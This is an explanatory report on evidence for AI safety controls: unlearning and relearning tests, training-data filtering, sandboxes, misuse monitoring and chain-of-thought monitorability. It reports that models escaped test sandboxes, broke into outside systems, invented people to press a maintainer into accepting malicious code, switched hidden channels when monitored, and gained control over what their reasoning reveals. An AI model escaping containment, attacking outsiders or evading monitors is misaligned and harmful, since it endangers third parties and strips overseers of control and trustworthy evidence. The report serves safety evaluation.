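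Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, demonstrated the difference with two small language models, one trained on English and Korean and the other only on English. They trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only model until the two gave almost identical outputs on both English and Korean text. Judging by its outputs, the bilingual model appeared to have unlearned Korean. They then trained both models on Korean, and the formerly bilingual one learned it much faster.

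To check whether the imitation was responsible, Lee and colleagues also trained a blank model to imitate the English-only one, and it learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model did. The bilingual model's advantage must therefore have come from something left in its parameters that its outputs didn't reveal. They found the same result with multiplication and division.

In a relearning test, testers retrain a model after unlearning and measure how much training it takes to restore the knowledge. If a little training restores a lot of it, the knowledge was probably still there.

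However, the retraining may have taught the model the answers again. To rule this out, Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, retrained on some facts and tested on others. One set contained major twentieth-century events and their years. Learning the year of one event doesn't reveal the year of another, so if retraining on four-fifths of the events restores the model's accuracy on the rest, those answers must still have been in the model. With every unlearning method they tried, retraining recovered at least 88% of the accuracy from before unlearning, provided the unlearning had left the model's other abilities largely intact.

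They also found that facts a model learned late in training seemed easier to remove than facts from its main training. Some researchers test unlearning by teaching a model invented facts, such as the birthdays of people who don't exist, and then trying to remove them. A method that passes this test may still fail on the knowledge developers worry about.

### What a model that never knew adds

If a model recovers its knowledge of biology after retraining on 13 million tokens (words or parts of words), nobody can tell whether that is a lot without a baseline to compare it with. Deeb and Roger considered the lack of a reliable baseline the main problem with relearning tests.

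A model that never learned the subject provides a baseline for judging unlearning. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) trained small models on English Wikipedia and removed biology in several ways. The table shows how much biology text each model then needed to match a model trained on everything.

| How the developer removed biology | Biology text needed to catch up |
|---|---|
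| Unlearning after training, with a leading method called RMU | 13 million tokens |
| Leaving out biology articles | 85 million tokens |
| Also leaving out medicine, chemistry and environmental science | 92 million tokens |
| Confining biology to one part of the model, then deleting that part | 92 million tokens |

The unlearned model needed only about a seventh as much text as the models that had never seen most of the subject, so it must have retained much of what it had learned.

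The baseline also limits what a developer can reasonably claim. Any model that can learn can learn biology, even if it has never seen a word of it, so "Nobody can restore this ability" is too strong a claim for any removal method. A better claim is that restoring the ability takes as much training as teaching it for the first time. This can be tested for a given set of training data and a given training method. The opposite suspicion, that some hidden knowledge remains, can't be falsified unless its defenders say how much faster the model should relearn.

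A model that supposedly never learned a subject may still have picked some of it up. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medicine from the training data in two ways, either leaving out whole documents about medicine or hiding individual medical words and phrases in every document. They then retrained their largest models on medical text. The model trained without medical documents needed 1.5 times as much text to catch up as the model unlearned with RMU, while the model trained with medical words and phrases hidden needed 13 times as much. An unlearning method can therefore look almost as good as never having learned a subject if the model used for comparison did learn some of it.

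In the same experiment, the unlearned model started worse than the filtered ones at predicting medical text but caught up first. Anyone who compared the models before retraining would have ranked them in the wrong order.

### Leaving the knowledge out

The strongest evidence for durable removal comes from filtering the training data, so that the model never learns the subject. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. One model saw all the data. For others, a program flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list associated with hazardous biology. The strictest filter removed every flagged document, about 8% of the total, while another used a classifier on some of them to determine which to remove.

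O'Brien and colleagues tested the models on public questions about biology that is related to weapons but not itself dangerous. Always choosing the longest answer gave a score of 46%, compared with the 25% expected from guessing, so the team set aside the questions that other models could get right from the options alone. The filtered models did much worse than the unfiltered one on the remaining questions, and their general abilities showed no loss.

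O'Brien and colleagues then tested relearning by training the models on up to 300 million tokens of text about the removed subjects, in 10,000 steps. The filtered models were more than ten times as resistant to relearning as models with controls added after training. Even training on ordinary Wikipedia articles quickly undid the added controls, but it did not increase the filtered models' knowledge of hazardous biology.

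Rathi and Radford's results suggest that filtering becomes more effective as models grow. Their largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power. When they removed whole documents instead of passages, the fraction was about 1/30. They chose medicine because models of this size are too weak to test for dangerous abilities. Nobody has published a similar test on the largest commercial models, which are far bigger.

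Filtering doesn't stop a model from using information it is given, a weakness that relearning tests don't reveal. When O'Brien and colleagues gave the filtered models a passage containing the answer, the models used it about as well as the unfiltered one. Showing that a model hasn't memorised something therefore doesn't show that it can't help with it, especially if the model is an agent that can search the internet. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a user who can find the passage may not need the model to read it. However, the model could still be useful for combining many passages.

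Sorting the data also produces errors. According to Shilov and colleagues, when the classifier from *Deep Ignorance* catches 98% of hazardous documents, only 44% of the documents it flags are actually hazardous. A developer must either lose useful science or let some dangerous material through. The last method in the table above, confining a subject to one part of the model, is meant to reduce this problem. That part tends to absorb examples of the subject even when they are unlabelled. The method slowed training by about 6%.

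### Can unlearning after training last?

Filtering only helps if the developer decides what to remove before training. For existing models, developers still hope for an unlearning method that survives retraining. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, cites the finding that existing methods mostly hide knowledge, much as refusal training does. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) notes that training on harmless, unrelated tasks can bring unlearned knowledge back, and that researchers don't understand well why.

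Some papers report better results with new methods, but their tests are often mild. *Explainable LLM Unlearning Through Reasoning* (2026) presents a method whose score for unlearning quality in biology fell only from 7.01 to 6.56 after retraining on 15 examples. O'Brien and colleagues used more than 24,000 documents. The 15-example test shows that a handful of examples doesn't always undo unlearning, but it provides little evidence about whether the method would withstand retraining on a larger collection.

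*Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) presents a method for image models that explicitly aims to slow relearning. That is sensible if the developer wants to make an attacker's work harder. But Deeb and Roger had already warned that relearning time is a poor measure of removal for methods designed to slow retraining. Such a method may obstruct the kind of retraining its designers expected and leave the knowledge in place for someone who trains the model differently.

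Lee and colleagues' approach is more promising because it changes what the parameters can contain. They first apply ordinary unlearning, then train a blank model to imitate the result. The blank model copies the unlearned model's behaviour without copying any knowledge still hidden in its parameters, and in some tests it relearned the removed material almost as slowly as a model trained on filtered data. Another version needs less computing power. It damages the unlearned model's parameters with random noise and repairs them by imitation. At its strongest setting, it matched perfect filtering with 60–80% of the computing power needed to retrain a model, and the developer had to label only 0.01% of the training data. Those figures come from small models and simple subjects such as arithmetic, where a perfectly filtered model was available for comparison.

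### Models that anyone can download

A company that runs a model on its own servers decides who may retrain it and has other controls besides unlearning. Once the company publishes the weights, anyone can retrain the model, and most of those other controls no longer apply. The public's protection then depends largely on how much retraining it takes to restore an unlearned ability.

O'Brien and colleagues don't think 10,000 steps of retraining is much in absolute terms. Each of their runs took about 17 hours on two high-end chips, and someone able to run 100 steps could easily run thousands. They expect good training data to be harder to get than computing power. The biology text they used came from a project that spent more than $200,000 on its data and questions, and truly dangerous material should be harder to assemble. But they note that nobody knows how the effort put into such data affects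 the result. One person who restored the ability could also publish the retrained model, and others could then use it without repeating the work.

For a downloadable model, the developer must show that no attacker with a realistic budget can restore the ability. Testing this requires a red-team proxy, such as a hired team with a stated budget and a free choice of data and methods. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that their tests give only a lower bound on how badly the models could behave, since a different approach might recover more. The developer can't repair or recall copies after publishing the weights, so the evidence has to be good enough before release.

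## Can a sandbox be shown to hold?

A sandbox limits what a model can reach without changing the model itself. The developer can write down those limits, unlike the knowledge that unlearning changes, which nobody can read directly from a model's parameters. *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* (2025), from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), describes the usual arrangement. When a model calls a tool, for example to run code, other software runs the call in an isolated environment. The model gets the result but has little access to anything outside that environment.

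### What a sandbox restricts

A sandbox can restrict an agent's use of the network, files, credentials (passwords and access keys) and computing time. The table gives an invented rule for each, with a way to check it.

| What the sandbox restricts | Example of a rule | Check before a run |
|---|---|---|
| Network | The agent can connect only to the server that runs the model | Try to open other connections from inside |
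| Files | The agent can change files in one folder only | Try to change a file somewhere else |
| Credentials | The sandbox contains no passwords or access keys | Search it for them |
| Computing time | The run ends after 12 hours | Set a one-minute limit and see whether an endless program stops |

Few other controls offer evidence as good as the checks on a sandbox. Each check has a known right answer. The developer can repeat the checks before every run and log the agent's attempts to cross the boundary during the run. The results also don't depend on how the model is inclined to behave. A model may refuse a dangerous request only because it recognises a test, but a closed network connection stays closed whether or not the model recognises one.

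However, someone who says that a sandbox holds is making three claims:

- The settings match the developer's intentions. This is an observable claim.
- No unknown flaw lets the agent out. Testing this takes a red-team proxy or a mathematical proof.
- The boundary covers every route by which the agent could do harm, including through other people. One failure can refute this claim, but neither tests nor proofs can establish it.

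In 2026, all three turned out to be false somewhere.

### The connection nobody checked

Anthropic tests its models' hacking skills by asking them to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of information. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the sandboxes for these tests should have had no internet access, and Anthropic told the models that they had none. But Anthropic and Irregular, an outside firm that built some of the tests, had misunderstood each other, and the models could reach the internet. In six runs, models broke into the real systems of three organisations. One model obtained several hundred rows of a company's data. Another published harmful software that ran on 15 outside systems.

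No model had to find a way through the boundary. An observable claim such as "This sandbox has no internet access" is not evidence until someone checks it, and in this case one attempt to connect from inside would have refuted it. Anthropic acknowledges that careful checks of the connections beforehand could have prevented the incidents.

The earliest of these incidents dated from April. Anthropic did not start looking until 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar case, and had found all three by the next day. It managed to reach two of the organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

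Looking for bad behaviour would have been a much harder way to discover the problem. An open connection can be found even in runs where the model behaves perfectly, but Anthropic found the intrusions in only six of the 141,006 runs it reviewed. A random sample of 1,000 runs would have had a 4% chance of including at least one of the six, and a sample of a tenth of all the runs would have had a 47% chance. Anthropic says in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had generally reviewed only a sample of its test records.

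The July search also missed an incident. Anthropic searched only the runs in which it believed a model could have reached the internet, but another set of runs also had access. In August, while collecting records for outside investigators, it found a fourth incident in that set, from January. An accurate record of each sandbox's settings would have shown which runs to search.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million records, including many from training and from tests unrelated to hacking. A first pass selected 9.2 million of them, which Claude reviewed. The search found the four known incidents, which served as reference cases, and no others as serious. Finding all four is reassuring, but with so few cases, a search that misses up to 53% of such incidents would still have at least a 5% chance of finding them all.

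Meta disclosed a similar failure on 6 August. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*, citing the Associated Press, attributes it to a misconfiguration during testing by Irregular, which also built Anthropic's tests. The misconfiguration let a Meta model reach the internet and exploit a weakness in an outside service. 程 (2026), in *OpenAI开始断网训练最强模型*, reports that the model, Muse Spark 1.1, read information from a real website and altered its database. 程 also lists Google among the companies whose models have caused safety incidents since the summer.

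Anthropic concluded that it had relied largely on one layer of protection, the sandbox's settings. It now asks partners who test its unreleased models with reduced controls to verify those settings before every test. It also wants limits written as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of statements about the environment. The original tests included a false statement about the environment, which gave the models a reason to treat real companies as part of the exercise. Anthropic's later replays suggest that this was only part of the explanation.

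The program that checks a sandbox's settings can itself be faulty, so it needs a reference case too. The developer can open one sandbox on purpose and confirm that the program raises an alarm.

### Flaws that nobody knows about

A sandbox can have all the right settings and still fail because of an error in the software that enforces them, which a check of the settings would not reveal. In the case that OpenAI disclosed on 21 July, its models used a previously unknown flaw in the testing system to reach the internet. They then broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while looking for the answers to a test.

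OpenAI responded by pausing part of its training for two weeks. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that the company used the time to strengthen its research environments, have red teams attack them and expand its monitoring. But on 20 September an internal research model found a gap in the network filtering of a restricted training environment, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). Kahn (2026) wrote in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that the improvements made after the July incident had proved insufficient.

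OpenAI discovered the second escape much faster than Anthropic discovered its open connections. Monitoring flagged the escape within 15 minutes, but the automatic shut-off failed and the model ran for about two and a half hours more, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026). That a shut-off works is another observable claim, because the developer can trigger it deliberately and see what happens. *Securing AI testing environments*, Australian government guidance from November 2026, recommends this test. It also recommends giving agents short-lived credentials that operators can quickly revoke, which limits the damage if the boundary fails.

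A red team can search a sandbox for unknown flaws, but finding a rare one may take very many attempts. Suppose each run independently has a 1-in-100,000 chance of finding a particular flaw. A red-team exercise of 1,000 runs has a 1% chance of finding it, while a testing programme as large as the one Anthropic reviewed, with 141,006 runs, has a 76% chance. The sandbox would probably pass the exercise and then fail during the larger programme. A developer therefore has to match the size of the exercise to the number of runs it plans, or use red-teamers who find flaws more often than models do in ordinary runs.

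In October, OpenAI had its strongest models attack its own sandbox boundaries, using a large amount of computing power. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* reports that the models escaped from hardened virtual machines (simulated computers meant to isolate whatever runs on them), found new paths to the internet and passed messages between tasks that were supposed to be isolated from each other. It adds that when OpenAI began monitoring one hidden channel between agents, the agents started using another. The exercise revealed flaws in the earlier boundary that OpenAI could then repair, but it can't show how many remain.

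A related kind of test measures the model instead of the sandbox. In March 2026 AISI introduced SandboxEscapeBench, which tests how well agents can break out of sandboxes. The results could help a developer decide how strong a sandbox a new model needs, but they wouldn't show that a particular sandbox is strong enough.

### What a proof covers

Formal verification can replace the search for flaws with a mathematical proof that a certain kind of flaw doesn't exist. Engineers first write a specification, an exact statement of what the program must do or never do. For a sandbox, it might require that a program in one compartment can never read another compartment's memory. They then prove that the program meets the specification for every possible input. If $P(x)$ is what the program does with input $x$, $X$ is the set of inputs covered, $S$ is the specification and $A$ stands for the assumptions,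 the result has this form:

$$A \;\Rightarrow\; \text{for every } x \in X,\; P(x) \text{ satisfies } S$$

A proof covers every member of $X$, including those a red team never tries. A separate program, the proof checker, verifies each step. Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction* that an AI system can write the proof even if it sometimes produces nonsense, because the checker rejects any invalid proof. The checker is small and people have verified it, so an invalid proof is very unlikely to get past it.

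The best-known example is seL4, the operating-system core, or kernel, from an earlier section. A kernel controls which programs can use which parts of the computer's memory, so a sandbox's isolation depends on it. According to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), verifying seL4 took 20 person-years, or one for every 435 lines of code. At that rate, a program of 200,000 lines would take 460 person-years, and ordinary operating systems are far larger.

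AI could make proofs much cheaper. According to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale*, AI coding assistants could already write proofs with guidance from human experts by late 2025, and full automation seemed only years away.

A proof applies only to the properties and conditions it specifies. Suppose engineers prove that a program can't crash with a memory error, provided it runs as a single sequence of steps and the input is no larger than a set size. Such a proof is much stronger than passing a million tests, because no input within the limit can be an exception. But it doesn't cover larger inputs, programs that do several things at once, or other kinds of error.

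Every proof also depends on its assumptions, as Spectre showed for seL4. A proof about a program's source code assumes that the compiler, which translates the code into processor instructions, doesn't introduce errors. Engineers can remove this assumption by proving the compiler correct. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) counts CompCert, a verified compiler from 2005, among the first big successes of software verification. But nobody can prove that the specification includes everything that matters, because that depends on what people want from the program.

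A proof about the kernel also doesn't show that someone has set up the sandbox properly. Anthropic's tests would have gone wrong even on a fully verified kernel, because the connection was open. A developer could verify the settings too, but would first have to write down which connections should be closed, and Anthropic and Irregular understood that differently.

For now, proofs are most practical for the small pieces of software that a sandbox's isolation depends on. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* considers it less risky to invest in verifying widely used programs of under 200,000 lines. For larger programs, it recommends other measures that can be applied sooner. A developer might therefore combine a verified kernel with red-team tests of everything around it.

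### Harm that never crosses the boundary

In July 2026, an AISI test led to attacks on real people even though the sandbox held. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) explains that the sandbox was meant to protect AISI's own systems. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access so they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' filters to measure the models' full abilities. No agent tried to break out of the sandbox or attack AISI.

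In 10 of 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against outside people and organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to press the maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but it acknowledges that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided because people were alert.

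The actions began on 25 July. On 28 July AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual data leaving a test system, and staff stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. Detection was far quicker than in Anthropic's case, but still up to three days late, because AISI had no monitor designed to watch these tests as they ran. Verma (2026) argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that this problem is general, and that the ability to detect a loss of control hasn't kept up with what AI systems can do.

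Cutting off internet access would have prevented these attacks, but an agent without it can still learn about the world outside its sandbox. In another experiment, AISI blocked an agent's access to outside networks, leaving only the internal connections it needed to reach language models. The agent still worked out which organisation was running it, the operator's full name and part of the layout of AISI's cloud systems. An agent trying to deceive its operator could use this information.

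To prove that a boundary covers every route to harm, someone would have to list all the routes, and nobody can show that such a list is complete. Some routes go through people, since an engineer may run code that the agent wrote, or a manager may act on its false report. A sandbox that let out no information would block these routes, but it would also make the agent useless.

A developer can at least make the boundary simpler. 程 reports that OpenAI has stopped giving models access to the live internet during training and instead lets them search a large stored collection of web pages. Checking that a sandbox has no outside connection is easier than checking that an agent uses a connection only in acceptable ways, because the second check requires judging each action. But this solution is hard to apply to released agents, since customers want them to send emails and use real websites.

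AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests after the incident. On 1 October 2026, it announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* that it had tightened its controls on internet access, started monitoring test runs live and reassessed how it designs tests and their environments. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped, and AISI has resumed most of its testing.

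Under the plans in AISI's incident report, staff must now justify giving an agent internet access, which used to be the default in these tests. They must also check that each task has a solution within the rules. In some of the July runs, faulty instructions led the agent to treat going beyond the task as the only way to succeed. An outsider with access to AISI's records could check whether staff follow both rules. It is harder to find out whether an agent could still get past the new boundary.

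### Stronger models make old evidence unreliable

AISI had considered open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models. By its own account, it didn't revisit that judgement quickly enough as models became more capable. The earlier tests may have been good evidence about the models used in them, but they couldn't show what a more capable and persistent model would do with the same access.

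The same problem affects evidence about a sandbox's flaws. Suppose that if a sandbox had a certain flaw, a weaker model would find it and escape in 5% of red-team exercises, and a stronger model in 80%. If the weaker model fails to escape in one exercise, the likelihood ratio is 0.95, so the odds that the flaw exists fall by only 5%. If the stronger model fails, the ratio is 0.2, and the odds fall by 80%. These figures are invented, but they show why a sandbox's good record with last year's models may be weak evidence that it will contain this year's.

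In Anthropic's replays, its newer models took harmful actions less often than Mythos 5. But AISI found that GPT-6 Astra took unsanctioned actions in simulations more often than OpenAI's earlier models did. Developers therefore have to test each new model, because it may behave better or worse than the last.

Anthropic now asks its testing partners to have the model under test red-team the sandbox before the main tests begin. The model examines the sandbox's settings for weaknesses, then tries to escape. It is told to stop and report if it succeeds. People supervise the model closely, and the sandbox has no internet access and ideally sits inside a second one. Because the main tests may involve thousands of runs, Anthropic recommends that this exercise be long too.

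This procedure avoids relying on a weaker model's failure to escape. But a model might still find a way out and not report it. The result also applies only to the model that made the attempt and the version of the sandbox it tested. Anyone who cites the result should name both, and the developer should repeat the procedure whenever it changes the sandbox or puts a stronger model inside.

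## Can monitoring be shown to catch what matters?

Monitoring is supposed to reveal when other controls fail. But it is hard to check whether monitoring works, because a company often learns of harmful activity only if its monitors find it.

### What companies monitor

AI companies monitor conversations, accounts, agents' actions and models' written reasoning, mostly with automated systems. For its GPT-5.6 models, released in July 2026, OpenAI used a fast classifier to pick out messages about biology, chemistry or computer security, and a slower AI model to judge which of those were dangerous. Accounts that raise enough concern may get a deeper automated review and sometimes a human one. Reviewing a whole account can reveal a plan that isn't clear from any single message.

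Human investigators also look for misuse. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, a page about its team of investigators, lists four sources of leads: detection tools, the company's enforcement team, intelligence partners and public information.

OpenAI has a separate monitor for agents that exceed their instructions, for example by deleting data nobody asked them to delete. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for a model released that September, this monitor examines the agent's chain of thought as well as its actions. It can pause a conversation, but it runs while the agent is acting, so harm may happen before it intervenes.

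Whether a monitor runs at all can be observed. OpenAI doesn't apply the agent monitor to Astra on one of its interfaces for software developers. On another, some requests carry nothing that links them together, so the monitor can't follow an agent from one request to the next. If a monitor catches 95% of harmful activity where it runs, but runs on only 80% of traffic, it catches 76% overall, assuming the harm is spread evenly across traffic.

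Such gaps can matter more than the quality of the monitor. Davies and Bearman (2026) report in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* that OpenAI thinks its monitor would probably have caught the break-in at Hugging Face if it had been running. OpenAI could test this by running the monitor on the records of the incident.

### A hundred conversations in ten million

A monitor's detection rate is the share of harmful cases it flags, and its false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases it flags. If harmful cases are rare enough, nearly all of a monitor's alarms can be false even when its detection rate is high and its false-alarm rate is low.

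Suppose 100 of 10 million conversations are harmful, and a monitor has a detection rate of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 1%. It flags 95 harmful conversations and about 100,000 harmless ones, so only one flag in about 1,050 is correct. A flag is strong evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 0.95/0.01, or 95. But the odds that any given conversation was harmful were only about 1 to 100,000 to begin with:

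$$\frac{100}{9{,}999{,}900}\times\frac{0.95}{0.01}\approx\frac{1}{1{,}050}$$

At five minutes per flag, human review would take more than 8,000 hours. For half the flags to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 100,000. The company could instead pass the flagged conversations to a second monitor. If the second monitor had the same detection and false-alarm rates and made its mistakes independently, about 90 harmful conversations and 1,000 harmless ones would remain flagged. But if both monitors wrongly flag the same biology lecture, that false alarm would remain.

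Test results can hide this problem because harmful cases are far more common in tests than in use. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) presents a collection of about 6,200 records of AI agents at work. In one part, 582 of 1,165 records are harmful. The table shows how the monitor from the example would perform on that part and in use.

| | Test set | Use |
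|---|---|---|
| Harmful cases | 582 | 100 |
| Harmless cases | 583 | 9,999,900 |
| Harmful cases flagged | 553 | 95 |
| Harmless cases flagged | 6 | about 100,000 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 99% | 0.1% |

Pramod and colleagues therefore avoid measures that depend on how common misuse is. They report a monitor's detection rate when its false-alarm rate is below 10%. In the example, that limit would still allow up to a million false alarms.

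They also checked whether the first alarm came in time, meaning after the agent committed to something harmful but before it completed the task. They tested 17 monitor set-ups on two kinds of misuse. On one kind, every set-up had poor timing, including those that were good at telling harmful records from harmless ones.

### What a ban count leaves out

In the example, reviewers could confirm the 95 harmful conversations that the monitor flagged, but the company wouldn't know about the other five. If staff read a random sample of 10,000 unflagged conversations, they would have a 0.5% chance of finding any of the five.

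The number of accounts a company bans measures its activity, so it doesn't show what monitoring missed either, even when it rises or falls sharply. Anthropic (2025) reported 1.1 million bans for the second half of 2024. Anthropic reported 690,000 for the first half of 2025 and 1.45 million for the second half.

Appeals provide some evidence about false alarms but none about misses, because only banned users appeal. In the first half of 2025, users filed 35,000 appeals and Anthropic reversed 1,000 bans. That is a low rate of admitted mistakes, but the number of appeals was only about 5% of the number of bans, and Anthropic judged the appeals itself.

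### Planting known cases

A company can estimate how much misuse its monitor misses by planting reference cases, such as conversations that experts have written to resemble misuse, and counting how many the monitor flags. If the monitor flags all of 100 planted cases, its miss rate is probably no more than about 3%, by the rule of three. If it misses five of the 100, the rate is probably between 2% and 11%. Both estimates apply to real misuse only if it resembles the planted cases, and experts can plant only the kinds of misuse they have thought of.

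OpenAI reported that its monitoring system for GPT-5.6 caught 94.8% of test cases in biology and 80.6% in cybersecurity. The cases included borderline or plausibly dangerous conversations from real use, conversations OpenAI's investigators had found, and synthetic examples of behaviour the company hadn't seen in use.

OpenAI made the test difficult on purpose, so the monitor may do better on ordinary misuse. But someone had already noticed all the real conversations in the test, and the monitor may do worse on kinds of misuse that nobody has noticed. OpenAI gives no false-alarm rate with these figures, so readers can't tell how many harmless conversations the monitor would flag. The figures are also weak evidence of how well the monitor would work against determined attackers. AISI found ways past the system's cybersecurity controls in every round of its testing, often within hours.

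### Estimating misses with two detectors

A company with two independent detectors can estimate its misses without planting anything. Suppose one detector finds 60 harmful accounts and the other finds 50, with 30 accounts in common. The second detector found 30 of the first one's 60, which suggests that it catches about half of all harmful accounts. Since it found 50, there should be about 100 in total:

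$$\frac{60\times 50}{30}=100$$

Together the detectors found 80 different accounts, so about 20 remain undetected. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake similarly, by marking the fish from one catch and counting how many are caught again in the next.

The method assumes that an account caught by one detector is no more likely than any other to be caught by the second. Detectors that miss the same kinds of accounts violate this assumption. Suppose there are another 100 harmful accounts whose users write in a language that neither detector handles. The detectors still find 60 and 50 accounts, with 30 in common, so the method still estimates 20 unseen accounts when there are 120.

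OpenAI's cybersecurity results suggest how large this error can be. Its monitoring system caught about 75% of cases by checking the user's request, 80% by checking the model's answer, and 81% overall. Suppose these figures describe the same 100 cases, and "overall" means that at least one of the two checks caught the case. Then both checks caught 74 of the same cases, and the formula gives an estimated total of 75 × 80 / 74, or about 81. Someone who didn't know the true total would conclude that the system had missed almost nothing, when it had missed 19 cases.

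Detectors that specialise in different kinds of misuse cause the opposite error. They flag few of the same cases, so the estimate comes out too high. A company should therefore choose detectors that look for the same misuse in very different ways. It could also check its monitor against reports from police or security firms. If outsiders report 20 accounts and the monitor had already flagged 15 of them, it caught about three-quarters of the misuse that outsiders notice. Twenty cases give only a rough figure, and outsiders mostly notice misuse that has already done damage.

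Developers can also keep logs and later search them for patterns that their monitors missed, as the Frontier Model Forum suggests. When investigators discover a new kind of misuse, they can look for earlier examples in the logs and count how many the monitor flagged at the time. This gives a detection rate for real cases, though only for misuse that someone eventually recognised. It also requires keeping users' conversations, but OpenAI has promised some customers that it won't retain their data.

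### What threat reports disclose

Some companies publish accounts of the misuse they find. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, in seven areas including cyberattacks, fraud and biological misuse. Such a report is good evidence that certain kinds of misuse happen, and it can also show how late the company caught them. One group, which Anthropic links to Russian espionage, targeted more than 20 organisations and copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components. Anthropic found the group only after it had done serious damage. If companies reported the time between the first misuse and the ban, readers could judge their monitoring better than they can from the number of cases.

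Anthropic describes its cases as the most notable and novel and warns that they "aren't typical misuse", so they can't show what share of misuse the company catches. Selection also affects a larger study of 832 accounts Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Anthropic found that attackers were using AI in the later, more complex stages of their operations. But it chose accounts for which it had enough detail, and attackers who reach those stages probably leave more evidence.

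The threat report also says that Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable and Mythos models, which have strong controls against it. Attackers may have tried these models and failed, or preferred models with weaker controls. Anthropic's monitors may also have missed them, though this would be less likely if the company published a high detection rate for planted cases on those models.

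### What written reasoning reveals

A model's chain of thought may reveal a harmful plan before the model acts on it. Davies and Bearman set out five conditions for relying on this reasoning to monitor the model. The model must need written reasoning for complex tasks, the text must be readable, and it must reflect how the model actually reaches its answer. The monitor must be able to recognise harmful behaviour from the text, and reading the text must work better than watching the model's actions alone.

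Researchers can test whether a chain of thought reflects the model's real reasoning by planting a known influence. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports on models that received questions with misleading hints. In 55.4% of the cases where the chain of thought acknowledged the hint's influence, the final answer did not mention it. A monitor that read the chain of thought as well as the answer would catch these cases, but it would still miss the 11.8% of influenced cases in which neither acknowledged the hint. The models had no obvious reason to hide the hints, so the share missed may be higher for a model with something to conceal.

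*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes tracking whether a person can follow a model's written reasoning and whether that reasoning contains every step needed for the answer. A fall in either measure would be an early warning that monitoring is becoming less effective. However, the test isn't designed to catch a model that deliberately writes misleading reasoning.

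OpenAI tests monitors more directly, by asking them what a model did on tasks where the right answer is known. The score counts both misses and false alarms, so a monitor can't do well by flagging everything. In these tests, monitors that could read the chain of thought did substantially better than those that saw only actions.

But GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought revealed less than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra wrote less, often left out the evidence that a monitor needed, and sometimes wrote nothing at all. AISI estimated that, without writing any reasoning, Astra could solve about half of the competition mathematics problems that take 31 minutes, while Sol could solve about half of those that take 4 minutes. AISI cautions that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training. If the estimate is right, Astra can do much harder tasks than Sol without leaving any reasoning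 for a monitor to read.

Astra is also better at controlling what it writes in its reasoning. OpenAI gave models problems to solve and told them how to write their reasoning, such as using only lowercase letters. For reasoning of about 1,000 tokens, Astra followed the instructions 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7% for the older GPT-5.5 Thinking. A model with this ability might be able to keep incriminating thoughts out of its reasoning.

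Davies and Bearman point out that a model may have this ability without ever using it to deceive. OpenAI also found no evidence that Astra can disguise the reasoning that difficult tasks require. The danger may therefore be mostly limited to harmful tasks that Astra can do without written reasoning, but it can do more of those than earlier models could.

### Does training erode the evidence?

As the first section mentioned, a model trained to produce harmless-looking reasoning can learn to mislead. Davies and Bearman cite Baker and colleagues, who worry that penalising a model for expressing bad intentions in its chain of thought could also teach it to mislead.

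Leaving the chain of thought out of the grading may not be enough to keep it informative. OpenAI is fairly confident that it put no significant direct pressure on Astra's reasoning, but Astra's control over its reasoning still increased during training, and OpenAI is still investigating why. A developer's promise not to grade the reasoning is therefore weak evidence that the reasoning remains informative, even if the developer keeps the promise. The developer has to measure how informative the reasoning is for each new model.

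Outsiders have trouble following the trend. Davies and Bearman chose one measure for each of their five conditions and checked what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind disclose. No company reported all five measures, but each measure was reported by at least one company. The companies also use different tests, which makes their figures hard to compare. Davies and Bearman recommend giving qualified outsiders access to the original reasoning so they can check the results.

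### Using monitors to test other controls

Monitoring can also provide evidence about other controls. If a monitor detects an agent outside its sandbox, the sandbox has failed, as OpenAI discovered in September. An absence of alarms is harder to interpret, because how much it shows depends on the monitor's detection rate.

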